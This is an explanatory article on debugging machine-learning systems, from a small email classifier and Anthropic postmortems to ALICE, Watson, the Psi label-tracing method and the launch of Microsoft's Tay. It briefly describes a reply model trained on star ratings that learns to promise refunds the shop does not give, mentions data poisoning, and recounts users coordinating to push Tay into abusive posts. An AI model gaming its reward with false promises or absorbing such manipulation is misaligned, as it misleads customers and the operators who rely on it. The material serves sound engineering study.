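# Debugging machine-learning models after failures, from Microsoft's Tay to today's chatbots

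## How debugging a learned model differs from debugging a program

Debugging means finding out why a program does something its developers did not intend, and fixing it. For most of computing's history, people wrote programs by hand, and a patient developer could follow the instructions to the error. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are fitted to data, so its developers have no hand-written rules to follow. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots all contain such models. Their failures range from misfiled emails to public abuse, such as the offensive posts that led Microsoft to withdraw its Twitter chatbot Tay in March 2016, about sixteen hours after launch.

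The standard for a good explanation of a failure is the same for a learned model as for a program. Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* treats debugging as a series of experiments in which the developer forms a hypothesis, predicts what should happen if it is true, and refines it after each test. The hypothesis becomes a diagnosis when it explains the earlier observations, including the failure, and predicts later ones, such as the failure's disappearance after a fix. Both explaining and predicting are harder with a learned model.

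### One small classifier

An online shop that sells kettles could sort its email into complaints and everything else using a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. A simple classifier counts certain words, multiplies each count by that word's weight, adds a constant, and labels the email a complaint if the total is above zero. If the weights are +1.2 for "refund", +0.9 for "broken" and −1.5 for "thanks", and the constant is −0.5, the email "Thanks for nothing, the kettle arrived broken" scores −0.5 − 1.5 + 0.9 = −1.1, so the classifier fails to label it a complaint.

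The −1.5 came from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit data or to score well on a reward. The shop supplied several thousand old emails, each labeled with the right answer, and a training program adjusted the weights in small steps to reduce the gap between the classifier's answers and the labels. Most customers who wrote "thanks" were content, so the weight for that word became negative. The code worked correctly, so a developer who looks for a faulty line will not find one.

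In this example, the weight can be edited by hand. At −0.3, the angry email scores +0.1 and counts as a complaint. But "Thanks, the refund arrived" rises from −0.8 to +0.4 and also counts as a complaint, because each weight affects every email that contains its word. A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights, and none of them is labelled with a word, which is why *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) calls it hardly possible for humans to debug the behaviour that weights encode.

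The angry email may not expose a bug. Before release, the shop tries its classifier on a test set of emails with known answers that were not used in training, and it gets 940 out of 1,000 right. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) contrasts this with a function that computes the day after a given date. The calendar determines every correct answer, so one wrong date is a bug. Nobody could write such a specification for "is this a complaint?", which is why the shop turned to machine learning. Kästner therefore advises developers to drop the term "model bug" and ask whether the model is good enough for its purpose. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) keep the word "bug" and apply it to any imperfection in the data, the learning program or its software framework that makes behaviour differ from what someone requires. Under that definition, what counts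 as a bug depends on the requirement, which may allow sixty errors in a thousand from a mail sorter but not a single abusive post from a public chatbot.

### Five places a fault can lie

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it has no bugs. The kettle shop example can illustrate one failure for each place where the fault might be.

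The fault may be in the training data. If a temporary worker labels every email about late delivery "other", for example, the classifier learns to do the same. Four engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) mentioned flipping labels by accident. Deliberately feeding a system bad training data so that it learns unwanted behaviour is called data poisoning. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) singled out faulty data as a new class of debugging problem, and outsiders still tend to suspect it first.

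The training objective can be wrong even when the data are accurate. The shop trains a second model to draft replies and uses customers' star ratings as its reward signal, a score used in training to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Drafts that promise refunds earn five stars, so the model learns to promise refunds that the shop does not give.

Faults can also occur in the code and data pipeline that prepares the examples and runs the training. If a script cuts every email off after 200 characters, customers who open politely and complain at the end will look satisfied in the training data. Faults like this seldom stop the program. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues about data that loaded with its dimensions in the wrong order. The program ran anyway, and the developer never understood how.

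The surrounding software is everything in the product except the weights: hand-written rules, filters, instructions, data pipelines and servers. The border is not sharp, because some of the code that prepares training data usually runs again in the product. At the shop, an old rule sends all mail from trade customers to the accounts desk before the classifier runs, and their complaints get lost. For a chatbot, the surrounding software includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before a user's conversation with a language model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about the company's programming assistant to three such changes: a lower default setting for how much the model reasons, a fault in the code that trims old reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length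 of replies. Customers who used the same models through the company's direct interface were unaffected, because the changes did not apply there.

Finally, every component may work as the developers intended, but conditions may differ from those they tested once the model is deployed, or released to real users. Suppose the shop opens a Belgian branch and receives complaints in French. The classifier has weights only for English words, and the test set was also in English, so the score of 940 in 1,000 does not apply to the French complaints. The same problem can arise more slowly through drift, which is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between that data and the right answers.

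Estimates of how often each place is to blame vary a good deal with the source studied. Humbatova and colleagues read 1,059 public code changes, bug reports and forum posts and interviewed 20 developers. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews but never in the public material, where the most common complaint was an array of numbers with the wrong shape. *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems* (Adnan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 of 64 machine-learning issues in four open-source projects required changes outside the production code. Of those 28, 17 concerned software libraries or machine configuration, five concerned prompts, and only three concerned data.

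Reports from people who run open language models themselves show a similar pattern. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) traces most of 431 crashes to the user's own environment or configuration. Those were also the most likely causes of the 239 cases of wrong output, but the tokenizer, which splits text into the word fragments (tokens) that a language model processes, was another prominent suspect. A company that runs its own service will have a different mix of causes. Still, it makes sense to check the environment, configuration and tokenizer before looking for a fault in the model's weights.

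### The working cycle

Debugging a deployed model takes six steps: detect the failure, reproduce it, locate the cause, correct it, check for side effects, and keep watching. Anthropic went through all six with a fault in how its software trimmed a model's reasoning. On 26 March 2026 the company released a change that was supposed to clear older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive.

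Detection was slow because the complaints at first resembled ordinary user feedback. Engineers then failed to reproduce the problem because an unrelated internal experiment was altering the conditions and a change in how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most sessions. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April. The original change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, none of which covered a session left idle for an hour. Developers respond to such a gap with a regression test, which they keep after a fix to detect new damage or a return of the failure. They also use monitoring, observing a deployed system's inputs, outputs and effects to detect failures.

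In practice, the steps overlap. Adnan and colleagues found that developers measured a model's performance during diagnosis, while comparing possible fixes, and again at the end. Some fixes that worked in a small experiment made predictions worse on a larger dataset, so the developers had to return to earlier steps.

### Why failures are hard to repeat

A developer who cannot reproduce a failure has no good way to show that it has stopped. The most familiar obstacle is chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one, so the same question can produce a harmless answer one time and an offensive one the next. Setting a control called the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but even then the answers can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports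 that sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause was changing traffic on the servers. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the word the model chooses. When the researchers forced a fixed order, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the fixed order took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

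Training also involves chance, since the weights usually start from random values. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) cites an earlier investigation that could reproduce only 3 per cent of the bugs it examined.

Chance also weakens the evidence that a fix has worked. Suppose each conversation independently has a 1 in 200 chance of showing a fault. If the fix did nothing, 200 clean trials in a row would still occur with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. It takes roughly 600 clean trials to bring that down to 5 per cent, which is more than most people run before announcing on social media that a chatbot's fault is gone.

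Failures can also be hard to reproduce because they depend on earlier conversation. An engineer who pasted an unhappy user's last question into a fresh Claude Code session would have found nothing wrong, because the fault appeared only after the user had been away for an hour. To reproduce a chatbot failure properly, a developer needs the whole conversation, the system prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model and software. Companies do not always let their engineers see all of this. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, lists the company's own privacy controls among the reasons an investigation went slowly.

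The hardest models to debug are those that use online learning, which updates a model from its users' inputs while it is in service. By the time someone reads a complaint about a bad answer, later inputs have changed the weights, and the model that produced the answer no longer exists unless the developers saved a copy.

### Causes, triggers and remedies

The root cause of a failure is the fault whose removal would have prevented it. The trigger is the event that exposed the fault. Software companies record both in a post-mortem, a written account of a failure with its timeline, causes, correction and lessons. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the practice as a way to avoid repeating an incident. Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an imaginary outage of a search engine for Shakespeare. Each failed search leaks some of the servers' resources, too little for anyone to notice until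 the discovery of a new sonnet brings 88 times the usual traffic. The surge is the trigger, but the document also lists the heavy load as a root cause. This is reasonable, since a surge that size might have overwhelmed even servers without the leak. Telling a root cause from a trigger therefore takes judgement more often than the definitions suggest.

People see what triggered a failure, which may not be its underlying cause. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of incidents from 2010 to 2017, lists the release of a new program version as the trigger for 37 per cent of outages, a configuration change for 31 per cent and a change in users' behaviour for 9 per cent. It therefore makes sense to check the latest change first, but the underlying fault may be older. From 5 August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model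 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour, and complaints jumped. Reversing that change would have reduced the complaints without fixing the routing error.

*Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) gives a stricter test. A set of conditions is a hypothetical root cause if at least one failed run meets it and no successful run does. It is definitive if every further run that meets it also fails, whatever else varies, and minimal if no smaller set of conditions would do. In the paper's worked example, the root cause is the new version of a software library. The first three runs suggest a hypothetical cause, an algorithm called gradient boosting, because only the classifier that uses it scores below the pass mark of 0.6. Further runs rule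 this out, since gradient boosting scores 0.7 with an older version of the library, while two other algorithms score 0.3 and 0.1 with the new one. The method works only for failures that recur every time their conditions hold. For a chatbot that misbehaves in one conversation out of 200, a developer has to compare failure rates instead, which takes many more runs.

After finding the cause, developers still have to choose a remedy. The kettle shop could add a rule that files any email containing "thanks for nothing" as a complaint. This is a block, which catches a particular input or output but leaves the weights alone, so "Thanks a lot, it came broken" still scores −1.1 and is still misfiled. Correcting the model means changing the weights, usually by training again on better data or with a better objective. This can fix many related errors, but it can also disturb answers that used to be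 right. A block is quicker and easier to undo, and so is a rollback, the return of a service to an earlier version, which often gives developers time to keep looking for the cause. If the fault is in the surrounding software, changing that software corrects it. For example, Anthropic removed the line about reply length from its system prompt after one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

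A patch can also hide another fault. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software that picks the next token occasionally dropped the most probable one, and they worked around it. In August 2025 they believed they had found the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, so they rewrote the code and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens that sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of speed.

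## Machine-learning debugging before March 2016

When Microsoft launched Tay, developers already had good ways to repair chatbots with hand-written replies, and methods for diagnosing learned models that answered separate questions with known right answers. A chatbot that learns from strangers is neither, and the older methods help explain why its failures are harder to trace.

### Chatbots written by hand

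For decades, chatbot developers usually wrote the replies in advance. One of the most successful chatbots of this kind was ALICE, first built in 1995. It won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-seeming program, in 2000 and 2001. In *History of Alice*, Wallace, the program's creator, counts about 41,000 rules in ALICE, compared with about 200 in ELIZA, an earlier program that imitated a psychiatrist.

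Wallace wrote the rules in AIML, a language he helped design for chatbots. Each rule pairs a pattern, which describes an input, with a template, which produces the reply. The simplest rules match one greeting and return another. Patterns can also contain wildcards, symbols that stand for one or more words. For example, "DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS" matches "Do you know who Socrates is?", with the asterisk standing for "Socrates". The template for this rule rewrites the question as "WHO IS SOCRATES" and sends it through the rules again, so that one stored answer can serve many phrasings.

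Several patterns may fit the same input, so AIML has a fixed order of preference. The software works through the input word by word, trying first the underscore (a high-priority wildcard), then the exact word, and finally the asterisk. If one path fails, it goes back and tries the next.

Suppose a user types "Necessity is the mother of invention" and ALICE replies "Tell me more about your family." The log shows that the input matched "_ MOTHER *", a pattern for sentences with "mother" in the middle. If the botmaster, Wallace's term for the person who maintains the rules, adds a rule for the exact sentence, the reply doesn't change, because the underscore at the start of the old pattern takes precedence over the word "necessity". A rule for "_ MOTHER OF INVENTION" works, because after "mother" the software tries to match the exact word "of" before the asterisk. Sentences about people's actual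 mothers still get the old reply.

A developer can therefore trace a bad reply from ALICE to one rule, or to a short chain of rules if a template passed the input along. This is more complicated when a carelessly written chain loops forever, or when a template chooses a reply at random or depends on the bot's previous sentence. But a person wrote every step and can read it, and a new rule affects only the inputs that reach it. By contrast, changing the weight for "thanks" in the kettle shop's classifier affected every email containing the word.

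ALICE's botmaster improved it mainly by looking through its logs for poor replies and writing new rules, starting with the most common inputs. This was practical because people repeat themselves. About 2,000 words accounted for 95 per cent of the first words that users typed. Software could suggest new patterns, but a person still wrote the replies.

Wallace considered automating that last step and advised against it. He reported that many users tried to sabotage the bot with false information, so someone had to edit whatever it learned. He compared an unsupervised learning machine to a child sent out to learn language "on the street". Even ALICE could repeat a user's words, since a template can copy whatever a wildcard matched into the reply. But the software stored details such as a name separately for each user, so one user's insult did not become part of everyone's bot. Some later explanations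 of Tay's tweets assume that Tay also used AIML.

### Watson's bad language

IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined stored text with learned weights. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010) describes how it searched hundreds of sources for possible answers and used more than 100 different programs to score the evidence for each one. Learned models then combined the scores into a confidence level.

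Around the time of the contest, the IBM researcher Eric Brown tried to teach Watson slang by giving it the Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written definitions. According to Lev-Ram (2013), in *Teaching IBM’s Watson the meaning of ‘OMG’*, Watson could not tell polite language from profanity, and in a test it swore when answering a researcher. It had also picked up some bad habits from Wikipedia. Brown's team of 35 built a filter to stop the swearing and removed the Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory.

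IBM's team used a filter to block bad language from Watson and removed the dictionary to correct the underlying problem. The filter was still useful after that because Wikipedia remained a possible source of bad language. The team could remove the dictionary because Watson looked for answers in stored documents, which developers can delete. Developers can't delete text this way once a model has absorbed the wording of millions of messages into its weights. IBM also had the advantage of finding the problem in its own tests rather than in public.

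Watson's separate scores made some other errors easy to trace. IBM slides give the clue "This Frenchman was 'The Father of Bacteriology'", whose answer is Louis Pasteur. A competing answer was "How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman". One of the scores was 16.2, on a chart whose scale stopped at 1. The researchers fixed the fault by capping the values.

### Ordinary error analysis

Most errors in learned systems are harder to spot. Developers had worked out ways to narrow down the cause, but Domingos (2012) complained in *A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning* that textbooks left out much of this "folk knowledge". The computer scientist Andrew Ng taught some of it in a Stanford lecture that was online by 2010.

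Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, start with a spam filter that gets 20 per cent of its test emails wrong. He lists eight plausible remedies, including more training emails, different features (the properties of an email that the model uses) and a different algorithm. Trying them one by one is slow, so he first compares the filter's error on the training and test emails. If the filter does much better on the training emails, it has probably fitted their peculiarities, and more examples should help. If it does badly on both, more examples will not reduce the error enough, and the filter probably needs better features. In the lecture transcript, Stanford's *MachineLearning Lecture11*, he describes Silicon Valley companies that spent six months on remedies that could not have worked.

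When a system has several stages, a developer can replace each stage's output in turn with the correct output and measure how much the whole system improves. Ng's invented example is a program that recognises faces with 85 per cent accuracy. Removing the background perfectly raises accuracy to only 85.1 per cent. Also marking the correct position of every face raises it to 91 per cent, so better face detection is worth far more effort than better background removal. The results can depend on the order in which the developer replaces the stages.

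Another of Ng's tests can detect a badly chosen objective. His group trained software to fly a model helicopter in a simulator, with the goal of minimising a cost based on the distance from the desired position. Suppose the software flies the real helicopter worse than a human pilot does:

- If it flies well in the simulator, the simulator is probably inaccurate.
- If it flies badly there too, and the human achieves a lower cost, the training algorithm has failed to minimise the cost.
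- If the human flies better but has an equal or higher cost, the cost is a poor measure of good flying.

A student asked what had been wrong with the helicopter, and Ng said that it was quite often the simulator.

The Watson team did error analysis on a much larger scale. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) explains that researchers could study one set of quiz clues but never looked at the clues they used for training and testing, so that they wouldn't tailor the system to the test. They grouped failures by type and estimated the "headroom" for each, meaning how much the whole system would improve if they completely solved that problem. Watson failed on one clue about the novel *Ivanhoe* because it contained both "his" and "her", and the software could not tell which person the answer should name. The problem looked common, but the headroom study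 found that such clues were extremely rare, so the team left it alone. They called the habit of fixing very narrow problems "mole whacking".

The Watson team also removed components to see what each contributed. The full system answered 71.1 per cent of 3,508 new clues correctly. Removing all 50 evidence-scoring components reduced this to 50.0 per cent, but removing any single one lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Each component had so many partial substitutes that the effect of removing it was hard to distinguish from noise, since a test on a few thousand questions could seldom detect a difference of less than half a point. The team therefore had to remove related components in groups, or add single ones to a much simpler version of Watson.

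Microsoft had its own tools for debugging models. *ModelTracker* (Amershi, Chickering and colleagues, 2015) describes a display that combines summary statistics with the individual examples behind them, so that developers can examine errors without interrupting their work on the model.

All these methods work best when a developer has many inputs with known right answers and cares about the overall score, as with a quiz machine. A public product can have an excellent average score and still make an intolerable mistake, as when Google Photos gave pictures of Black people a racist label in 2015. In open conversation, most inputs also have no single right answer to compare with the output.

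### Costs that build up after release

Error analysis describes a model at one moment, but the system around it keeps changing. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, argues that learned systems are quick to build and expensive to maintain. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work later that results from moving quickly now. The paper argues that learned systems have the usual technical debt of software, plus more that comes from their dependence on data.

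The engineers sum up one problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the kettle shop added a count of exclamation marks to its complaint classifier and retrained it, the weights for "refund" and "broken" might change too, because training sets all the weights together. Removing an input or changing a training setting can have the same effect. An improvement to one part of a system can therefore cause errors in parts that nobody changed.

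A data dependency arises when a model relies on information that another system produces. If another team supplies a customer-satisfaction score that runs ten points too high, a model trained on the score learns to compensate. When the other team corrects its mistake, the model keeps compensating, and its predictions get worse. Programmers have tools to find out which pieces of code rely on which others, but Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were much less common. They suggested keeping a fixed copy of the incoming data until someone has checked the new version, although the copy may go out of date.

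Some dependencies cause trouble only after people have forgotten them. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbers but keeps both the old and new numbers in its model during the transition. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, although the model still depends on them for some products. Other teams may also start using a model's predictions without telling its developers, who then cannot know what a change will break.

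Feedback loops are harder still to test in advance. In a direct loop, a model influences the data that will later train it. A shop's recommendation model, for instance, may learn from customers' clicks, but customers can click only on the products it has shown them. A loop can also pass through a second system. If one model chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, a change in either may affect what people click, and therefore the other's training data. Even models at rival investment firms can affect each other through the stock market. Sculley and colleagues point out that such loops make a model's behaviour hard to predict before release, and that slow loops are especially hard to detect. A chatbot that learned from the replies to its own posts would be in a direct loop, and a test without real users would leave out their side of it.

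For this reason, the engineers recommend monitoring the live system as well as testing it. One simple check compares how often a model predicts each outcome with how often that outcome occurs. Another sets a limit on actions, such as the number of messages a filter marks as spam, and alerts a person when the system reaches it. They also recommend automatic responses where people would react too slowly. These sensible precautions mostly concern quantities. A limit on the number of posts, for example, would not stop a chatbot that published abuse at a normal rate.

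The paper draws on its authors' experience and does not measure how common or costly each problem is. It acknowledges that technical debt has no strict metric. Its most dramatic example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code rather than learned weights. The example still shows how much damage an automated system can do before anyone finds the fault.

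### Tracing a wrong answer to wrong labels

*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* proposed a way to identify the training examples responsible for a particular mistake, which neither error analysis nor monitoring does. The paper is dated 24 March 2016, the day after Microsoft launched Tay, and two of its five authors were at Microsoft Research. The timing is a coincidence, and the paper does not mention Tay.

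Its main example is a developer who trains a classifier to separate pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals. The classifier works well, except that it labels a small car as an animal because a faulty script had marked all five cars in the training data as animals. The developer first tries to work backward from the error, as she would with an ordinary program. This does not help, because the classifier's answer depends on all the weights and each weight depends on all the training examples.

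She then changes the label on one training picture and retrains the classifier, but it still classifies the test car as an animal. Even when she picks one of the mislabelled cars, the other four are enough to preserve the error. The answer improves only when she changes several cars' labels at once. But she does not know in advance which pictures to change together, and a set of 1,000 examples has about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets.

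#### The probability of sufficiency

The researchers compare this to an election that candidate A wins by 56 votes to 45. No single voter decided the result, since A would still have won 55 to 46 if one supporter had switched. Yet each vote for A contributed, and would have been decisive if the others had been evenly split. The researchers therefore judge a label by its effect in many alternative versions of the training data, in which other labels differ too.

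Their measure, the probability of sufficiency, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. For each training label, the method considers the alternative versions in which that label differs from the recorded one and the classifier does not make the error. It then restores the recorded label and checks whether the error returns:

PS = Pr(the error occurs once the recorded label is restored | the label was different and there was no error)

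A score near 1 means that restoring the label would usually be enough to bring the error back, and a score near 0 means that it rarely would.

A simplified version of the car example shows how the score is calculated. In this version, the classifier gets the test car wrong whenever at least three of the five training cars are labeled "animal". If the first car's label is changed to "vehicle", the classifier is right when no more than two of the other four cars are labeled "animal", which is true of 11 of their 16 possible combinations. Restoring the first car's wrong label brings the error back only when exactly two of the others are labeled "animal", as in 6 of those 11 combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, the first car's score is 6/11, or about 0.55. A picture of an elephant that had no effect on how the test car was classified would score 0.

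The actual method assumes that most recorded labels are right, so it gives more weight to combinations that change only a few of them, rather than treating all combinations as equally likely. If each of the other four labels in the simplified example has a 10 per cent chance of changing, the first car's score rises to about 0.93.

#### Avoiding repeated training

Calculating the scores directly would mean training a new classifier for every alternative version. The researchers' tool, Psi, fully trains the classifier only once and records some of the intermediate values. It also uses each alternative version to test many labels, instead of generating a new set of versions for each label.

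The main saving in computation comes from an approximation. Logistic regression, one of the two methods that Psi supports, adjusts its weights in many small steps, like the classifier in the kettle shop. Psi takes the weights recorded just before the last step and recalculates only that step with different labels. Each label then makes a simple, separate contribution to the result, so Psi can find the new answer by addition. This assumes that changing a few labels would have made little difference to the earlier steps.

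The other method, boosted decision trees, uses many trees that each sort examples into groups through yes-or-no questions, then adds up the trees' scores. Psi assumes that the questions stay the same when a few labels change. Under that assumption, a training example can affect the model's prediction for a test example only if the two fall into the same group in at least one tree.

#### What the tests found

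To test Psi, the researchers introduced systematic errors, like those a faulty script might make, into 10 per cent of the training labels for 2,000 film reviews and 4,000 census records. They chose a word that occurred in 10 per cent of the reviews and marked all of those reviews as negative. In the census data, they marked everyone in one demographic group as having a high income. Psi then searched for the labels that had caused the new mistakes. The researchers changed the labels it flagged, without inspecting them first, and measured the error on separate data.

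| Data and method | Flagged labels that were wrong | Error with original labels | Error with 10% wrong | Error after changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviews, logistic regression | 58% | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| Reviews, decision trees | 100% | 18% | 26% | 21% |
| Census, logistic regression | 70% | 19% | 25% | 23% |
| Census, decision trees | 100% | 18% | 24% | 19% |

Random guessing would have found wrong labels only 10 per cent of the time. The changes reduced the error in all four cases, but never quite to its original level. Psi did better with decision trees because fewer training examples could affect each prediction. With logistic regression, every label slightly affects every prediction, so the labels that cause errors are harder to identify.

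Psi had mixed results at finding random label errors. In an artificial dataset with two clearly separate groups, 93 per cent of the labels it flagged for logistic regression were wrong. In another, where logistic regression already misclassified 47 per cent of examples, only 11 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong, about as good as guessing. The added errors had barely changed the predictions there, which left Psi with little to trace. Psi did better with more failures to work from. In a test on the film reviews, adding 18 misclassified examples raised the share of flagged labels that were wrong from 45 to 54 per cent.

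The researchers also changed labels one at a time, starting with the highest scores. The classifier improved until they reached a score of about 0.28, then got worse, presumably because they were corrupting more correct labels than they fixed. That cutoff is not a general rule, and the paper suggests plotting the error for each new problem to find a suitable one. In ordinary use, a person would examine the flagged examples before changing any labels.

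#### Where the method stopped

Psi handled thousands of training examples, while industrial systems had millions, according to the paper. Psi did not support neural networks, the layered models behind modern chatbots. The following year, researchers applied influence functions to neural networks, which addressed part of that gap.

Conversation posed a more basic problem. The developer in the example can recognise and correct the wrong label because she knows that a car is a vehicle. A chatbot's training data may consist of messages that people wrote, with no labels to correct. An insulting message can accurately record what someone typed and still be a bad example for the bot.

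Hostile users also undermine the assumption that only a few examples are wrong. A group trying to teach a bot abuse can supply hundreds of similar messages, and removing any one of them may change nothing, just as correcting one car did not help the developer. The probability of sufficiency allows for changing several examples together, but Psi's shortcut becomes less reliable as the number of changes grows.

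Psi explains a classifier after training, using values recorded during training. When a chatbot learns online, training never finishes, and the bot's replies can change what people write next. To apply the same method, developers would have to save both the incoming messages and copies of the weights before they knew which reply they would need to explain.

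## Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter and Microsoft's response

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated a flippant 19-year-old American, and people could talk to it on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft's research division had built it with the Bing search engine team to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to study conversation. A spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that Tay was only for entertainment, but that whatever it learned would "inform future products".

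### What Microsoft disclosed about the design

On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had not said which AI techniques Tay used. According to the company's description on Tay's website, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai*, Tay's main source was anonymised public data that the developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". A staff that included improvisational comedians wrote further material.

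Microsoft's description is consistent with Tay looking up stored sentences, composing new ones from learned weights, or doing both. If Tay stored sentences, developers could delete them, as IBM deleted the Urban Dictionary from Watson.

Tay also had some protection against sensitive subjects. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, it gave prepared responses on topics such as the 2014 death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Journalists disagreed about whether it also had word filters. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, wrote that Microsoft had apparently installed none, even for racist labels and common expletives. But BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cited sources at Microsoft who said that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Both accounts could be partly right if the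 filters covered only some words, or only some of the ways Tay produced text.

The most important claim on Tay's website, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", was also the vaguest. The site then promised a more personal experience. Microsoft researcher Kati London had said much the same before the launch, and the longer version of her remark, quoted by Walker (2016), was about Tay speaking to each user more appropriately. Tay could store a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, postcode and relationship status, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, and Microsoft could keep anonymised conversations for up to a year.

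Microsoft never said what it meant by "smarter." It could have meant that Tay would remember facts about the person it was talking to, as ALICE did, or, more ambitiously, that Tay used online learning, so that one person's messages could change what it told everyone else. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) argued that Tay was designed to reuse text from its users, but that "learning" and "smarter" were poor words for this.

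### XiaoIce, the Chinese predecessor

Microsoft had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce ("Little Ice"), in China since May 2014 and hoped that Tay would repeat its success. XiaoIce's developers later explained how it worked in far more detail than Microsoft ever gave for Tay. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that mostly looks up replies instead of composing them.

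XiaoIce's main database holds pairs of remarks and replies. The developers collected the first pairs from social networks, forums and news comments. They removed personal information, inappropriate content and replies that did not suit XiaoIce's character, an affectionate 18-year-old. When a user sends a message, the software retrieves up to 400 candidate replies from pairs that match it. A learned model scores each candidate for relevance, consistency with the conversation and fit with the character, and the software picks at random from those that score above a threshold. If no candidate is valid, or if the user's message contains improper content, XiaoIce uses a reply that staff wrote in advance.

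After the launch, the developers began adding XiaoIce's own conversations to the database. By May 2018 these conversations had provided more than 30 billion pairs, which supplied 70 per cent of XiaoIce's replies. This is the kind of direct feedback loop that Sculley and colleagues warned about. Filtering the pairs before they enter the database is therefore an important safeguard.

XiaoIce also had a neural network that composed new replies, but Zhou and colleagues date it to the August 2017 version, 17 months after Tay's launch. Even then it worked poorly alone. Human judges gave the lowest of three ratings to 66.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 35.0 per cent for retrieved replies and 23.1 per cent for a combination of the two. Tay may therefore have relied on retrieval too, but Zhou and colleagues do not discuss Tay, and their table of releases shows none in the United States before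 August 2016.

| Feature | XiaoIce | Tay |
|---|---|---|
| Source of replies | Mostly stored conversations, after filtering | Filtered public data; retrieval is only an inference |
| Use of past chats | They supply later replies | Microsoft promised improvement through chat but did not explain the method |
| Hand-written replies | For improper messages, or when no candidate is valid | Staff wrote some, but how Tay chose them is unknown |
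| Comments on pictures | From comments on similar pictures, or from a model that generates them | Users saw captions, but the method is unknown |
| Neural network that composes replies | From August 2017 | Unknown |

The two chatbots also had different users. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) contrasts the censored Chinese web that XiaoIce drew on with the open Twitter that Tay joined. XiaoIce's nearly two years in China without a comparable scandal were therefore weak evidence that a similar design would be safe in the United States.

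### From launch to withdrawal

The most detailed clock times come from *Tay AI*, an entry on the internet-culture wiki Know Your Meme, and are best treated as approximate. Tay posted its first tweet, a version of "Hello World" with an emoji, at 8:14 a.m. Its early tweets were harmless, though OnMSFT noticed that it sometimes repeated itself.

The start of the abuse is harder to date. Around 2 p.m. Eastern time, someone told users of /pol/, a political section of the message board 4chan, about Tay. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with the bot. A later retrospective in the AI Incident Database describes the 4chan post as a call to flood Tay with abusive language. But BuzzFeed News reports that individual users first found they could make Tay post almost anything, then others noticed and joined in, and word also spread on 4chan and a similar board, 8chan.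 If that is right, the message boards made an existing problem much larger, and Microsoft's later account of a coordinated attack describes only part of what happened.

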